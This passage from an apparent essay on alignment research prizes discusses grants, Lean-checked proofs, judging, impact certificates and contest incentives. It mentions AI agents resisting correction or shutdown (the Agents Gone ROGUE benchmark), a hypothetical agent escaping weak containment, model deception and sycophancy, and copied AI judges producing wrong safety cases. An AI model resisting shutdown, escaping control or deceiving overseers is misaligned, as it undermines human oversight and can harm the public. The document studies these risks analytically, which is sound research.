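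The rules on content address several kinds of recklessness. Harms will not fund work that he expects to notably speed up AI capabilities, even if it also helps with corrigibility. He is less likely to fund work that makes corrigibility look safer than it is. He has also set aside prize money for one of his critics. Another critic argued that public work on corrigibility does more harm than good because an obedient superintelligence could give a few people enormous power. Harms replied that a good enough argument for that view could also win a prize.

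The exclusion of capability work depends on one person's forecast, and Harms acknowledges risks that the exclusion doesn't cover. In the first round of grants, he was relatively relaxed about applicants who had built impressive things with language models, some of whom may later work on capabilities at a company such as Anthropic. Developers might also train their models to pass a corrigibility benchmark without making them corrigible. One prizewinning project, *Agents Gone ROGUE*, is a corrigibility benchmark that gives AI agents ordinary computer tasks in which finishing the job conflicts with accepting correction or shutdown.

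Despite its enthusiasm for prizes, the fund has so far spent more on grants than on its $75,000 in awards. In the first grant round, more than 100 applicants asked for about $2.5m, and eight received a total of $132,000. Hudson's new research group got $20,000 of that, on top of the prize for a finished paper. The grant paid for the next paper, much as the Board of Longitude's advances kept Harrison working between trials.

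### What each format bought

The essay contests mainly drew attention to a problem, though they also produced a few lasting results. They suit a funder who does not yet know what to ask for, or who wants to find new people. The narrower contests produced reliable negative results and tests that others could use, but their sponsors had to do much of the work first, by training models, planting faults or building scoring tools. Retroactive awards can reward a theorem that no sponsor would have thought to request, but there is little evidence so far that they have led to work that would not otherwise exist.

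New prizes still use the broad format. Cambridge Digital Minds, a University of Cambridge programme, is accepting entries for its *Inter-AI Morality Prize*, on how AI systems treat one another, until 1 May 2027. Entries can be experiments, benchmarks or proposals for governance, and the first prize is $20,000 with follow-on funding. Apart Research's *Agent Attribution Hackathon* (2026), a weekend contest due to begin on 11 December, is for work on telling rogue AI agents from ones that people are steering. Its entry form includes a question about whether entrants want to publish. The AI Alignment Prize, by contrast, accepted only published work, so anyone with a dangerous result would have had to choose between the money and keeping the result private.

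### A prize for solving alignment

Delaney considers a prize of perhaps billions of dollars for "solving alignment", which would be thousands of times larger than any of these. It could attract people who would never write an essay for $5,000. But the smaller contests support the usual objection that nobody can specify the win condition. The AI Alignment Awards invited entrants to define the shutdown problem more rigorously, so part of the prize money was for defining the problem. One judge, Nate Soares, had been the lead author of a founding paper on it.

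A contest's win condition can also be impossible to meet. Snyder's theorem shows that no shutdown method can satisfy both of the conditions it covers, but a sponsor might reasonably have required both, and contestants might have spent years finding out that no one could win. A sponsor can reduce this risk by paying people to look for flaws in the win condition before opening the contest, as Christiano paid for objections to his scheme.

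Delaney's panel of researchers would remove the need for a written specification, but researchers disagree about what remains unsolved. In his comments on the AI Alignment Awards, Holtman said he considered the technical side of corrigibility mostly solved, with mathematical proofs, and thought the open problem was getting developers to use the methods. The organisers were offering up to $100,000 for progress on the technical side. A panel with members from both camps might never agree to pay. If the sponsor chose only people who shared a view of the problem, they would agree more easily, but their agreement would be weaker evidence of progress.

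A funder could instead offer a large prize for a specific goal, such as $50m for a method that finds nearly all the hidden triggers in a new set of large models. Independent teams would plant the triggers, and nobody would tell the contestants which models were clean. A winning method might still miss dangerous behaviour that arose by accident in training, which may look quite different from a planted trigger. But developers could use the method at once, and Jane Street's contest showed that the problem is not too easy.

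## Judging entries when quality is hard to check

A prize rewards whatever passes its test, so if weak work can pass, a larger prize attracts more weak work. Sponsors of alignment prizes have four main ways to test an entry.

| Test | Work it suits | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Machine-checked proof | A theorem about when an AI system accepts correction | The theorem may not describe any real system |
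| Hidden test set | A method for finding planted triggers | Natural faults may look different |
| Replication by another team | A training method that reduces deception | Both teams' tests may share a flaw |
| Expert opinion | A new research direction or a better statement of a problem | Experts often disagree |

### Proofs that a computer can check

A formal proof spells out every step, down to the basic rules of logic, so that a computer can check it (Hales 2026, *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*). Lean is a language for writing such proofs. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers, which he had made with the AI model Claude. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres 2026) reports that Alpöge published only the code because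 written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages.

Volunteers confirmed a proof of the Riemann hypothesis within about a day, although no referee could read its 17 million lines of code. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) lists four checks: that the formal statement was the real Riemann hypothesis, that the code compiled, that it proved exactly that statement, and that several independent programs accepted the proof.

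A sponsor could run a contest the same way, by publishing the theorem it wants proved as a Lean file and using a program to check that each entry proves exactly that theorem. The volunteers tested an inert copy of Alpöge's proof so that malicious code in the original could not interfere, and a contest would need the same precaution.

Lean can check a proof, but the theorem it checks may not be the paper's main claim. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, some of them with Lean code. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a blog post by the mathematician Kevin Buzzard, reports that three were later retracted because of a sign error, all of them papers without Lean code. But the Mastodon user theHigherGeometer (2026) quotes Buzzard's count that in about 38 of 290 cases the code did not state the main theorem, though OpenAI had never said that it did. One paper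 announces a proof of a conjecture open since 1960, while the headline theorem in its code is a corollary from later in the paper. A sponsor who paid for any result "checked in Lean" could easily have paid for a paper whose main theorem Lean had not checked.

Experts had already vetted a formal statement of the Riemann hypothesis. Alignment researchers have no agreed formal statement of "this system accepts correction", and writing one would be a large part of the research. An entrant might also prove the sponsor's theorem through a loophole in a definition. The Clay Mathematics Institute's *Millennium Prize Description and Rules* (2018), which governs its $1m prizes for seven mathematical problems, lets the institute pay a small separate award for a counterexample that only shows that a problem needs restating. An alignment sponsor could likewise reward whoever finds the loophole, and then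 correct the definition.

### Targets that machines can hit

Most alignment results are experiments, which a sponsor can score on hidden data or ask another team to repeat. AI systems are already good at meeting such targets. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (August 2026), Chen, Wen and Kirchner asked AI agents to reduce ten faults in AI models that public benchmarks measure, such as deception and sycophancy. The agents proposed and tested training methods and data, and reduced all ten faults while largely preserving the models' general abilities.

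Anthropic reports that the best methods also worked on benchmarks the agents had not seen and on models up to 4.7 times larger. For deception, the agents closed 85% of the gap between the starting score and a perfect one, whereas human researchers closed 20%. The agents may have done better partly because they could test and revise their ideas. The results on unseen benchmarks and larger models are good evidence that the agents didn't merely learn the test, but weaker evidence about forms of deception that no benchmark designer thought of.

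The work is also cheap. In an earlier Anthropic experiment, nine agents did 800 hours of research for about $18,000, or $22 an hour. At that rate, a $50,000 prize would buy more than 2,200 hours. A sponsor with a good benchmark might do better running the agents itself than holding a contest. It could spend the prize money on new benchmarks, since someone first had to decide that these ten faults mattered and work out how to measure them.

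### How far experts agree

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether AI models can judge proposals for safety research. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the proposals, and experienced researchers scored them from one to five. The researchers then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

Before the discussion, researchers' preferences agreed an estimated 53% of the time, little better than chance. After the discussion, agreement rose to 68%, counting only judgements that researchers felt strongly confident about. Some researchers had disagreed about whether a technique would work, while others had misread a proposal. The final benchmark contains 92 pairs of proposals whose scores differed by at least two points, and estimated agreement on those pairs was 77%.

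The 77% therefore applies to fairly easy cases. A jury choosing between its two best entries has a harder choice. But prize judges usually see finished work, with data or a proof, so they should do better than people comparing plans.

The highest-scoring model, Claude Fable 5, picked the experts' choice 60% of the time, with a margin of error of about ten percentage points. Claude Opus 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance, although both were among the strongest models on general tests of AI agents. The test had only 92 pairs, too few to reliably rank one model above another.

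Fable 5 did better, at 69%, on 74 pairs in which the two proposals answered different questions. Baig and colleagues found some evidence that when both proposals answer the same question, models focus too much on how well each one answers it. That is a bad sign for contests, where every entry answers the same question. Delaney's hope that AI might take over some of the judging looks premature for open-ended work, even though AI agents can already do much of the work with measurable results.

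Adding more AI judges may not help much. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) argues that AI agents could produce a convincing but wrong case that a dangerous model is safe, even if none of them is trying to deceive anyone. One reason is that agents with the same weights and training data tend to make the same mistakes. Suppose five judges are each wrong 20% of the time. Their majority verdict is wrong about 6% of the time if their errors are independent, but 20% of the time if they are copies of one model and always err together. The copies would also all agree, which makes their verdict look more reliable than it is.

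### When entries cost almost nothing

The maintainers of curl, a free tool for transferring data, paid people who reported security flaws until the end of January 2026. According to TechRadar's *Curl will stop bug bounties program due to avalanche of AI slop*, they said they stopped because the payments had tempted people to invent flaws and had overloaded the project. ITPro's *A torrent of AI slop submissions forced an open source project* reports that seven submissions had arrived within sixteen hours.

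AI had also helped the project. According to *curl Removes Bug Bounties*, Daniel Stenberg, the lead maintainer, knew of more than a hundred good AI-assisted reports that had led to corrections. But the maintainers also had to spend time ruling out bad reports that had taken their authors almost no effort.

A flood of bad entries also makes a fairly good test much less useful. Suppose judges pass 80% of good entries and mistakenly pass 5% of bad ones. If a contest receives 10 good entries and 90 bad ones, about 8 good and 4.5 bad entries pass, so nearly two-thirds of the shortlist is good. If 1,000 more bad entries arrive and the judges remain just as accurate, about 54 bad entries pass and only 13% of the shortlist is good.

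Good writing no longer helps judges much in identifying strong entries. *IdeaTaste* (2026) compared research proposals by AI models with papers that human researchers published in 2026. In a blinded review, experts found that the AI proposals came closest to the human papers in presentation and fell furthest behind in expected success.

Academic publishing has a similar problem, even without prize money. The preprint server arXiv limited each submitter to two papers a month from 1 October 2026, after monthly submissions roughly doubled in two years. Times Higher Education reported that the total still rose in October, to a record 42,152. A limit on each person does little to reduce the total if more people submit, although the total might have risen further without it.

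STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, allows each author five submissions for its 2027 edition and publishes them with the authors' names. Its committee explained in *STOC 2027: Explaining the New Policies* that AI has made it much easier to write papers on important problems without understanding them, so each submission must include a video of an author explaining the work. Despite these rules, the public list reached 1,665 submissions in November, about twice as many as in earlier editions. The videos may still help reviewers decide how closely to read each paper. A prize sponsor could go further and question the finalists live, since their answers would be harder to script.

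### Deposits, paid reviewers and critics

A refundable deposit mainly costs careless entrants, whereas a limit on entries restricts careful and careless entrants equally. Suppose an AI-written entry costs $2 to produce and has a one-in-a-thousand chance of winning $50,000. It wins $50 on average, so its author can expect to gain $48 by sending it. A $100 deposit, which the sponsor returns only for serious entries, would turn that gain into an expected loss of about $52. The Royal Agricultural Society used its five-shilling fee in much the same way.

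But $100 is a lot of money for a student in a poor country, and a sponsor that keeps forfeited deposits has a reason to call entries frivolous. The sponsor could waive the deposit for newcomers whom an established researcher vouches for, and give the forfeited money away.

Somebody still has to read the serious entries. The Alignment Journal pays its reviewers, and a $15m programme supports mathematicians who review AI-produced research. If a prize paid two reviewers $100 an hour to spend three hours each on an entry, each entry would cost $600 to review. ARC's contest on latent knowledge drew 197 proposals, so reviewing them all this way would have cost about $118,000, on top of the $274,000 it paid in prizes. Reviewers should spend some of that time discussing entries with each other, which seems to have improved agreement in the TASTE study. The bigger problem is that the best reviewers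 would usually otherwise be doing alignment research. Paying them per entry also gives them a reason to rush, or to let an AI model write the review.

Critics could save reviewers time, because checking one alleged flaw is often easier than judging a whole paper. In November 2026 the mathematician Ravi Vakil posted a 940-page, human-written draft proof of the Riemann hypothesis by Alessandro Masullo. Within hours, readers using AI models had reported problems in it, according to Torres. AI may therefore be a useful critic even where it is a poor judge of overall quality.

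A sponsor could publish its shortlist and pay people who find serious flaws in the entries, as Christiano paid for objections to his alignment scheme. But this is a bug bounty, and it could attract reports of invented flaws, as curl's did. The sponsor should pay only for flaws that judges can reproduce, such as an input on which a safeguard fails.

### The Clay Institute's two-year wait

The Clay Mathematics Institute avoids a flood of entries by refusing direct submissions. Authors must first publish in a qualifying outlet, normally a refereed journal with a worldwide reputation. The solution must then survive at least two years of examination and win general acceptance among mathematicians. The institute then decides whether to appoint a committee to examine it. The journals' referees do most of the screening, and the institute expects any plausible solution to be "effectively unmissable".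 That assumption is safe for the Riemann hypothesis but not for alignment research, where Harms missed Hudson's paper when it came out.

The process can take much longer than two years. Grigori Perelman put his proof of the Poincaré conjecture online in 2002, and the institute awarded the prize in 2010, according to Naru News' *What are the Millennium Prize Problems* (2026).

The two-year wait has not yet begun for Alpöge's proof of the Riemann hypothesis, because he has released code but no refereed paper. If a journal published the proof in June 2027, the institute could not award the prize before June 2029 under its present rules. The institute may relax its requirements for where a solution is published if experts advise that a published solution is probably correct. That could start the wait sooner but would not shorten it.

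The Clay Mathematics Institute's *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (2026), dated 4 December, gives no date for a decision. The institute welcomes the proof as a historic event but expects that reaching "the required state of rigorous human understanding" will be arduous. It concedes that its rules predate modern proof checkers but still wants both correctness and the broad acceptance that comes from understanding.

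Mathematicians have only started on the second part. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) is a 265-page guide written with the help of three AI systems. The November draft reduces the Riemann hypothesis to thirteen other statements, none of which it proves outright.

Waiting two more years will add almost nothing to confidence that the proof is correct. It may show whether people can explain the proof and use its ideas elsewhere, and it leaves time to settle who deserves credit. OpenAI solved another of the institute's problems, on the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid motion, in September 2026, and credit for that solution is already in dispute. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster questioned whether the company had drawn on his unpublished work with Alpöge. OpenAI denied doing so and says it will not claim the prize. The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes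 its Navier-Stokes proof* points out that a formal check cannot settle where ideas came from.

A sponsor of alignment prizes could pay for correctness and understanding separately. It might pay a third of a prize as soon as a computer verifies the proof of a theorem, and the rest once other researchers have explained the result and shown that its assumptions fit real AI systems.

Experimental work needs a different kind of wait, because developers may stop using the tested models within two years. It would be better to withhold the prize money until the safeguard has been shown to work on the next two generations of models. Even this delay would protect the sponsor's budget more than the public, because developers could still adopt a faulty safeguard in the meantime.

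### Juries that come back

A rolling jury pays some of the money early and the rest after more evidence has arrived. For work published in 2026, one jury might award $200,000 in 2027, another $300,000 in 2029 and a third $500,000 in 2032. Each would reconsider the whole year's work, including papers that earlier juries ignored. The Corrigibility Research Fund already does something similar on a small scale by letting the same work win more than once.

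Delaying most of the prize can make overclaiming unprofitable. Suppose an honest paper has a 20% chance of winning $100,000 from a single jury, and exaggeration raises the chance to 30%. Exaggerating then increases the author's expected winnings from $20,000 to $30,000. Now suppose the first jury awards only $20,000, and a second jury awards the other $80,000 three years later. By then, other researchers have exposed half of all exaggerated papers, which win nothing more, and the rest have the same 20% chance as an honest paper. The honest author still expects $20,000 in total, but the exaggerator expects only $14,000. If authors discount later payments at 20% a year, the honest author's expected winnings are worth about $13,300 and the exaggerator's about $10,600.

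The result depends on how many exaggerations are discovered. If nobody tried to replicate the work, the second jury would know little more than the first, and authors would again gain by exaggerating. The sponsor should therefore set aside money for replication between juries. It could also ask authors to state at the start what they expect a replication to find, so that a later jury can compare that prediction with what the replication found.

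Later juries may defer to the earlier awards, so some members should be new. They may also reward a gamble that merely turned out well. The sponsor has to commit the prize money irrevocably, or researchers will doubt that the 2032 jury will have any to award. Judging the same work three times also takes more expert time, which is already scarce. After the first round, a jury could save time by considering only papers that somebody has since used, replicated or refuted.

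## Why rewards without penalties favour risky projects

A jury that returns after three years can refuse to pay for work that other researchers have since refuted, but it cannot impose a penalty. A project that caused a disaster and one that merely failed both earn nothing. Ofer and Cotton-Barratt (2022) argue in *Impact markets may incentivize predictably net-negative projects* that people may therefore fund a project for its chance of a reward even if everyone expects it to do harm.

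### Harm and failure pay the same

Impact certificates are shares in the credit for a charitable project. Astral Codex Ten's 2022 blog post *Impact Markets* gives the hypothetical example of someone who needs $1m for a plan to end malaria in Senegal. Success would be worth $5m to the people there. Investors buy all the shares for $1m. If the plan works, a foundation buys the shares for $5m and the investors make $4m. If it fails, they lose their $1m. The foundation only has to recognise success, while the investors have to forecast it and risk their own money.

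The price of a certificate cannot fall below zero, so an investor who cares only about profit treats a disaster like an ordinary failure. Suppose a team plans to run an AI agent with weak containment to learn how it might escape from a test environment. The experiment costs $50,000, and a sponsor has offered $1m for a useful result.

| Outcome | Chance | Effect on the public | Prize |
|---|---|---|---|
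| Useful result | 10% | $1m benefit | $1m |
| Nothing | 80% | None | $0 |
| The agent escapes and does damage | 10% | $10m harm | $0 |

The team can expect to win $100,000 and spend $50,000, which leaves a profit of $50,000. For society, the expected benefit is $100,000 and the expected harm is $1m, so after the $50,000 cost the expected value is −$950,000. A grantmaker who saw these figures would turn the team down, but a prize sponsor may not hear about the experiment until it is over.

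The example doesn't depend on shares or trading, because an ordinary prize has the same one-sided payoff if it rewards success and doesn't penalise harm. Certificates add to the problem because a team without $50,000 can raise it from investors, who would pay up to $100,000 for the whole certificate. Investors would have the same effect if they bought researchers' future winnings, as the Corrigibility Research Fund hopes they will.

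One-sided payoffs also affect how people carry out worthwhile projects. Suppose the team could remove the danger by containing the agent properly, but this would slow the work and cut the chance of winning from 10% to 8%. It would cost the team $20,000 in expected winnings and spare other people an expected $1m of harm. Inadequate precautions are probably a more common danger in alignment than harmful projects, because few researchers would start a project they thought was harmful, but many could persuade themselves that their containment was good enough.

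### Collateral

A commenter on the essay proposed that everyone who wants a reward should first post collateral, which the funder would destroy if the project turned out to be harmful. Let p be the chance of winning, R the prize, c the cost, q the chance of harm, d the chance that the funder detects the harm, and K the collateral:

expected profit = pR − c − qdK

The team stays out if K is greater than (pR − c)/(qd). In the example, this threshold is $500,000 if the funder always detects harm, $1m if it detects harm half the time, and $5m if it detects one case in ten. Detection could easily be that poor for a capability advance, because outsiders may never learn which published finding helped a developer build a more powerful model.

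It takes less collateral to persuade the team to use proper containment. If detection is certain, $200,000 of collateral reduces the expected profit from weak containment to $30,000, the same as with proper containment. Any more than that makes proper containment more profitable.

A fixed sum also deters some projects that are worth doing. Suppose another project has the same cost and the same chance of a prize, but carries a 10% risk of $200,000 in harm instead of $10m. Its expected benefit of $100,000 exceeds the $70,000 total of its cost and expected harm. A collateral requirement large enough to stop the escape experiment would stop this project too. The funder could instead charge a team the amount of damage it actually causes, divided by the chance of detection. That would stop only the escape experiment, but its team would have to put up at least $10m to cover the possible charge.

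Posting collateral would cost even a perfectly safe team money. If the team borrows $500,000 at an interest rate ten percentage points above what the escrow account earns, it loses $50,000 a year, so one year in escrow uses up its whole expected profit. Holding the money longer gives the funder more time to notice harm but costs safe teams more.

Most researchers could not borrow such sums. A student who can post only $20,000 would expect to lose $2,000 of it on the escape experiment, leaving an expected profit of $48,000. If the sponsor insists on $500,000, it will mostly attract AI companies and people with rich backers.

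Another commenter predicted that a rival exchange would attract the traders by not requiring collateral. Others replied that charitable funders would refuse to buy certificates on that exchange, and that the certificates would be worthless without those buyers. The collateral requirement could therefore survive, but only as long as nearly all the funders insist on it.

### Insurance and docked rewards

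With insurance, the team would not have to set aside the full cost of a disaster. In one version commenters proposed, the team would buy a policy covering any harm its project did, as later assessed by a panel everyone trusted. An insurer who understood the escape experiment would charge at least $1m to cover a 10% chance of $10m in damage. The team could not expect to recover that from a prize worth $100,000 on average, so it would either drop the experiment or contain the agent properly, which would make the policy cheap. The insurer would also have a reason to inspect the containment before the experiment started.

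The premium is hard to set. Insurers normally price risks from past claims, and novel AI experiments have no long record of claims. The team will probably know more than the insurer about how careful it intends to be. The policy also has to begin when the project does, and one commenter pointed out that few people at that stage expect to sell their impact. Insurance therefore suits an announced contest better than a retroactive prize.

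An insurer's losses are limited as well. One with $50m in assets loses $50m whether the damage is $50m or $50bn, so it will undercharge for the larger risk unless a regulator stops it. No company could pay for a catastrophe that killed much of humanity. Insurance could work for a hacked server or a leaked dataset, but the essay was mainly about risks to human survival.

Funders could also penalize a harmful project by paying the researcher less for beneficial ones. This needs no money in advance, so it does not exclude poor researchers, but it does little to deter those who expect few other rewards. For a researcher who expects $300,000 from other prizes, a 10% chance of forfeiting all of it cuts the expected profit on the escape experiment from $50,000 to $20,000. Funders would have to agree on the policy beforehand, and a researcher could try to avoid it by running risky projects through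 a separate company. For an established researcher, losing colleagues' trust may be a stronger deterrent than either.

Short selling, or betting that a price will fall, does not help. A certificate with a 10% chance of being worth $1m is worth $100,000 today, whatever happens in the other 90% of cases. A trader who bets that it is worth less will lose money on average, even if they are right that the project is harmful.

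### Paying for expected value

The Impact Markets team, three people who were building a market for certificates, favoured a remedy that costs the researcher nothing. The funder works out the project's expected value before it began and the value it achieved, and pays the lower of the two. The escape experiment had an expected value of −$900,000 even before its cost, so the funder would pay nothing for it, however well it turned out, and the researchers would have no financial reason to start.

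This rule underpays projects that are unlikely to succeed. Suppose a safe project costs $200,000 and has a 10% chance of producing a $10m benefit. Its expected value is $1m, so that is the most the funder will pay if it succeeds. The researcher can expect only $100,000 and won't take it on, although the project is clearly worth doing. A funder could instead pay the full $10m for any success that had looked worthwhile beforehand, judged by its expected value. But then a dangerous project that barely met that standard would earn as much as a safe one with the same result.

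Either version requires judges to estimate, after a success, how risky the project was beforehand. Ofer and Cotton-Barratt warn about hindsight bias, the tendency to see an outcome as more predictable than it was. Suppose the escape experiment succeeds, and the judges now think it had a 30% chance of success and a 1% chance of harm. They would estimate its expected value at $200,000. With a pass mark, the sponsor pays the full $1m and the gamble is profitable again. If the sponsor pays only that estimate, the team had a 10% chance of winning $200,000, so it could expect $20,000 from an experiment costing $50,000. Judges can therefore make larger mistakes under the second rule before the gamble becomes profitable.

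A written forecast from before the work began would help more. One participant in the discussion suggested that researchers publish their plans first, so that funders could say whether they would refuse to pay. Independent forecasters could record their estimates of the chances of success and harm at the same stage. A published plan would also make it harder for researchers to begin with something safe and add dangerous parts later. The Impact Markets team replied that a certificate covers only the project it describes. That is true of a certificate for a particular paper, but one for "starting an organisation" could cover almost anything.

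Advance forecasts require some of the work that retroactive funding was supposed to save. Astral Codex Ten accepts this, but suggests that spotting possible bad effects is easier than predicting whether a project will work. This is less clear for alignment, where researchers disagree about which findings are dangerous, than for a medicine with familiar side effects. Requiring researchers to register plans would also rule out surprise awards like Hudson's, so a sponsor might exempt pure theory, which is unlikely to hurt anyone while it is being written.

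One careless funder can undo all this, because the price of a certificate depends on the most that any future buyer will pay. Nine careful funders do not cancel out a tenth who buys results that look good. In the escape experiment, the team would still expect a profit if it thought such a funder would more likely than not pay $1m for a success. Ofer and Cotton-Barratt also expect the careless rule to spread more easily because it is simpler to explain.

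### The reply from the market's builders

The Impact Markets team said it had spent most of the time from June 2021 to March 2022 thinking about these dangers. It argued that long-running prizes do not routinely cause catastrophes, and that anyone with money and a large Twitter following can already reward whatever they like. It doubted that many investors would back a project unless major funders had said they wanted that kind of work. The team ran the market on an ordinary website, where it could delete certificates or shut everything down.

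The team also thought the benefits were large. If one project in ten succeeds, a funder who buys only successes needs to assess only a tenth as many projects. Investors in other countries and professions might find good projects that grantmakers would never hear about.

The history of prizes is reassuring only about contests in which failure does little damage. A bad reaping machine wasted its maker's money and the judges' time, but a failed experiment with an AI agent could hurt people outside the contest. Donors can already reward dangerous work, but that offers little reassurance. Ofer replied to this argument that no large retroactive market existed for reducing the risk of human extinction, so a successful one would tempt people who currently have no incentive to do such work.

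Another commenter compared certificates with limited liability, which means a company's shareholders can't lose more than they invested. Companies take harmful risks too, yet most countries accept limited liability because it encourages people to back new ventures. A participant answered that a start-up usually grows if its product is good and stops if it is bad, and that people it harms can sue. The worry about certificates was that they might fund activities with lasting effects that nobody could stop afterwards. That distinction seems right for alignment prizes, because a sponsor can withdraw a flawed benchmark but can't recall a published attack method or a model that thousands of people have downloaded.

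People who build an impact market have the same incentive to take risks as the people who trade on it. If they can later sell certificates for founding it, they gain if it succeeds and lose little if it ends in disaster. Ofer and Cotton-Barratt therefore wanted funders to pay for building impact markets only in advance. The Impact Markets team had accepted entries about impact markets in its own contest, partly to reward people for finding solutions to the dangers, but said it was ready to exclude such entries in future.

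Evidence from trials is scarce. The team's 2022 trial was a month-long contest for posts on an online forum, so entrants had little opportunity to do harm. Judging the entries could still be hard. A supporter of the project thought an essay on the future of nuclear war might be both the riskiest submission, because it could give ideas to bad actors, and the most valuable.

A larger trial could also look safe by luck. If every project had an independent 1% chance of causing a disaster, a trial of 50 projects would still have about a 60% chance of finishing without a disaster. A funder would learn more by checking whether certificates attracted projects that careful grantmakers had rejected as dangerous, since it could count those projects without waiting for an accident.

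### Gambling to beat a rival

Contests can encourage gambling even when outsiders face no risk. In *Gambling in Contests* (2012), Seel and Strack analysed a game in which each player starts with the same sum and privately decides when to stop gambling. Anyone who reaches zero must stop, and the player who stops with the most money wins the prize.

Suppose two players start with $100 each and the bets are fair. If one stops immediately, the other can keep betting until they have $101 or nothing, and will win the contest about 99% of the time. So neither can safely stop at $100. When both play as well as they can, each is equally likely to finish with any amount between zero and $200.

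Players take bigger risks when there are more of them. With ten players and fair bets, Seel and Strack's formula implies that half finish with less than $2, although the average is still $100 and a player can finish with as much as $1,000. A contest with many entrants may therefore produce a better winner but a much worse typical entry. In an alignment contest, a team with a sound monitor might risk a last-minute change that would probably weaken it, because a monitor that is only sound is unlikely to win.

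Players keep gambling even when the bets lose money on average. They lose the most when the odds are only moderately bad, because they stay with mediocre bets longer than with terrible ones. Seel and Strack point out that paying people for their absolute performance instead of their rank would remove this reason to gamble.

Whether a sponsor should worry depends on what happens to the losing entries. *Reward Design in Risk-Taking Contests* (2021) extends the model and finds that a single prize always produces the best top result. But a cautious sponsor that cares about all the results does better with more equal prizes when the gambles lose on average. A failed attempt at a theorem mostly wastes its author's time, so a single large prize may be acceptable for theorems. For experiments on live AI agents, the sponsor has to care about every entry, which favours several similar prizes or payment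 for meeting a fixed standard. Neither arrangement would make entrants take harm to outsiders into account, so the sponsor would still need rules on containment.

A laboratory test only partly supports the theory. Embrey, Seel and Reiss (2024), in *Gambling in risk-taking contests*, had 240 students watch a number that started at 15 and moved up or down by one every quarter of a second. Whoever stopped at the higher number won €1.50. When the number had a 47% chance of rising at each step, students let it run 82% of the time and finished with an average of 12.9, compared with the 13.7 the theory predicted.

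The same students also played without a rival, with a chance of winning that depended only on their own number. Stopping immediately was now the best choice, but they let the number run 79% of the time and finished with 12.7. The contest was therefore not the only reason they gambled, and some may have enjoyed it. The stakes were also tiny, and a prize worth several years' salary might make people more careful or more desperate.

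### Rewards and sanctions in a race

Teams competing to finish first have another reason to take risks, because precautions slow them down. *Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2020) models a race between two AI teams for a large prize. A safe team pays for precautions, while an unsafe team skips them and moves faster. If an unsafe team wins, it may suffer a disaster that wipes out its gains. Over many simulated races, teams tend to copy whichever approach has earned more.

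| Risk of disaster | With s = 1.5 | Better for the two teams together | What most teams end up doing |
|---|---|---|---|
| r below 1 − 1/s | Below 33% | Unsafe | Unsafe |
| r between 1 − 1/s and 1 − 1/(3s) | 33% to 78% | Safe | Unsafe |
| r above 1 − 1/(3s) | Above 78% | Safe | Safe |

In the middle range, the teams would do better if both were careful, but a careful team loses the whole prize to a reckless rival. Han and colleagues tested two ways for safe teams to change this. A safe team can slow an unsafe rival with a sanction, such as refusing to collaborate, or speed up a safe rival with a reward, such as sharing staff or knowledge. Sanctions and rewards both also slow the team that uses them.

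Sanctions generally reduced unsafe behaviour more than rewards in the middle range of risk, even when they were not very efficient. Rewards did better only when they slowed the giver considerably but sped up the recipient by much more. Unlike rewards, powerful sanctions that barely slowed whoever imposed them also discouraged risk-taking in the low-risk range, where it is beneficial in the model. Han and colleagues conclude that rewards are the safer choice when the risk is unknown, and that sanctions may be better when it is clearly high.

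That advice depends on who suffers from a disaster. In the model, only the team that took the risk loses anything. If a disaster also did outsiders harm worth nine times the prize, the same arithmetic would make careful work better for society once the risk exceeded about 3%, rather than 33%. With dangerous AI research, a sanction that deters too many risks may then do much less harm than a reward that deters too few. The incentives in the model are also changes in speed that competitors impose on each other, so the results are of little use for deciding how large a cash prize or fine should be.

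*Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) adds the option for two teams to agree before the race to work safely, with a sanction only for a team that breaks the agreement. This reduced unsafe behaviour in the middle range without suppressing it in the low-risk range. In the main version, teams willing to pledge skip their own precautions if the rival refuses. That would be a terrible rule for experiments with dangerous AI systems, but the paper reports similar safety results in a version where those teams stay careful regardless.

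A prize sponsor could borrow the pledge and punish teams for breaking it instead of waiting for harm. In the escape experiment, the sponsor could require proper containment, inspect some teams without warning and disqualify any that broke the rule. Without inspections, a team would have a 10% chance of winning if it used weak containment and an 8% chance if it followed the rule. If the sponsor inspected more than a fifth of the teams and caught every breach among them, a team using weak containment would have less than an 8% chance. It would then do better to follow the rule, even without posting collateral.

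This works only if the sponsor knows which precautions matter and learns about the experiment before it starts. The sponsor of a retroactive prize could announce in advance that it will pay only winners who can produce records of how they contained their models.

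## Credit for being first, and the rush to publish

A prize sponsor can disqualify a team that skips precautions, but researchers also race for credit that no sponsor controls. Under science's priority rule, most of the recognition for a discovery goes to whoever publishes it first. In 1858 Charles Darwin was still working on a full account of natural selection when he received a manuscript from Alfred Russel Wallace and realized he might lose his claim to the idea. *Researcher's Dilemma* (Bobtcheff, Bolte and Mariotti, 2015) recounts that he then decided to publish a sketch of "about a dozen pages or so". The Linnean Society heard both men's papers at the same meeting that July.

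### The case for the priority rule

The priority rule looks harsh, because a team that finishes a week late may have done equally good work. *The Role of the Priority Rule in Science* (Strevens, 2003) defends it as a way to spread researchers across different approaches to a problem.

A simple example, not Strevens's own, shows how this could work. Ten researchers want to solve a problem, and exactly one of two approaches will succeed. Everyone gives approach A a 70% chance of being right and approach B 30%. The first person to find the answer receives 100 units of credit, and everyone working on the right approach is equally likely to be first. If all ten choose A, each expects 7 units, while anyone who moves to B alone expects 30. Researchers therefore keep moving until seven work on A and three on B, when everyone expects 10. If a funder instead paid people equally for working on the most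 promising approach, all ten would choose A, and nobody would find the answer if B was right.

Romero (2017), in *Novelty versus Replicability*, objects that this defence assumes published findings hold up. If the first answer may be wrong, repeating the work is valuable, but the priority rule gives little or no credit for it. The objection is strong for experiments on AI safeguards, where a result may depend on one model or one test, and much weaker for theorems that a computer has checked.

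### What a scooped team loses

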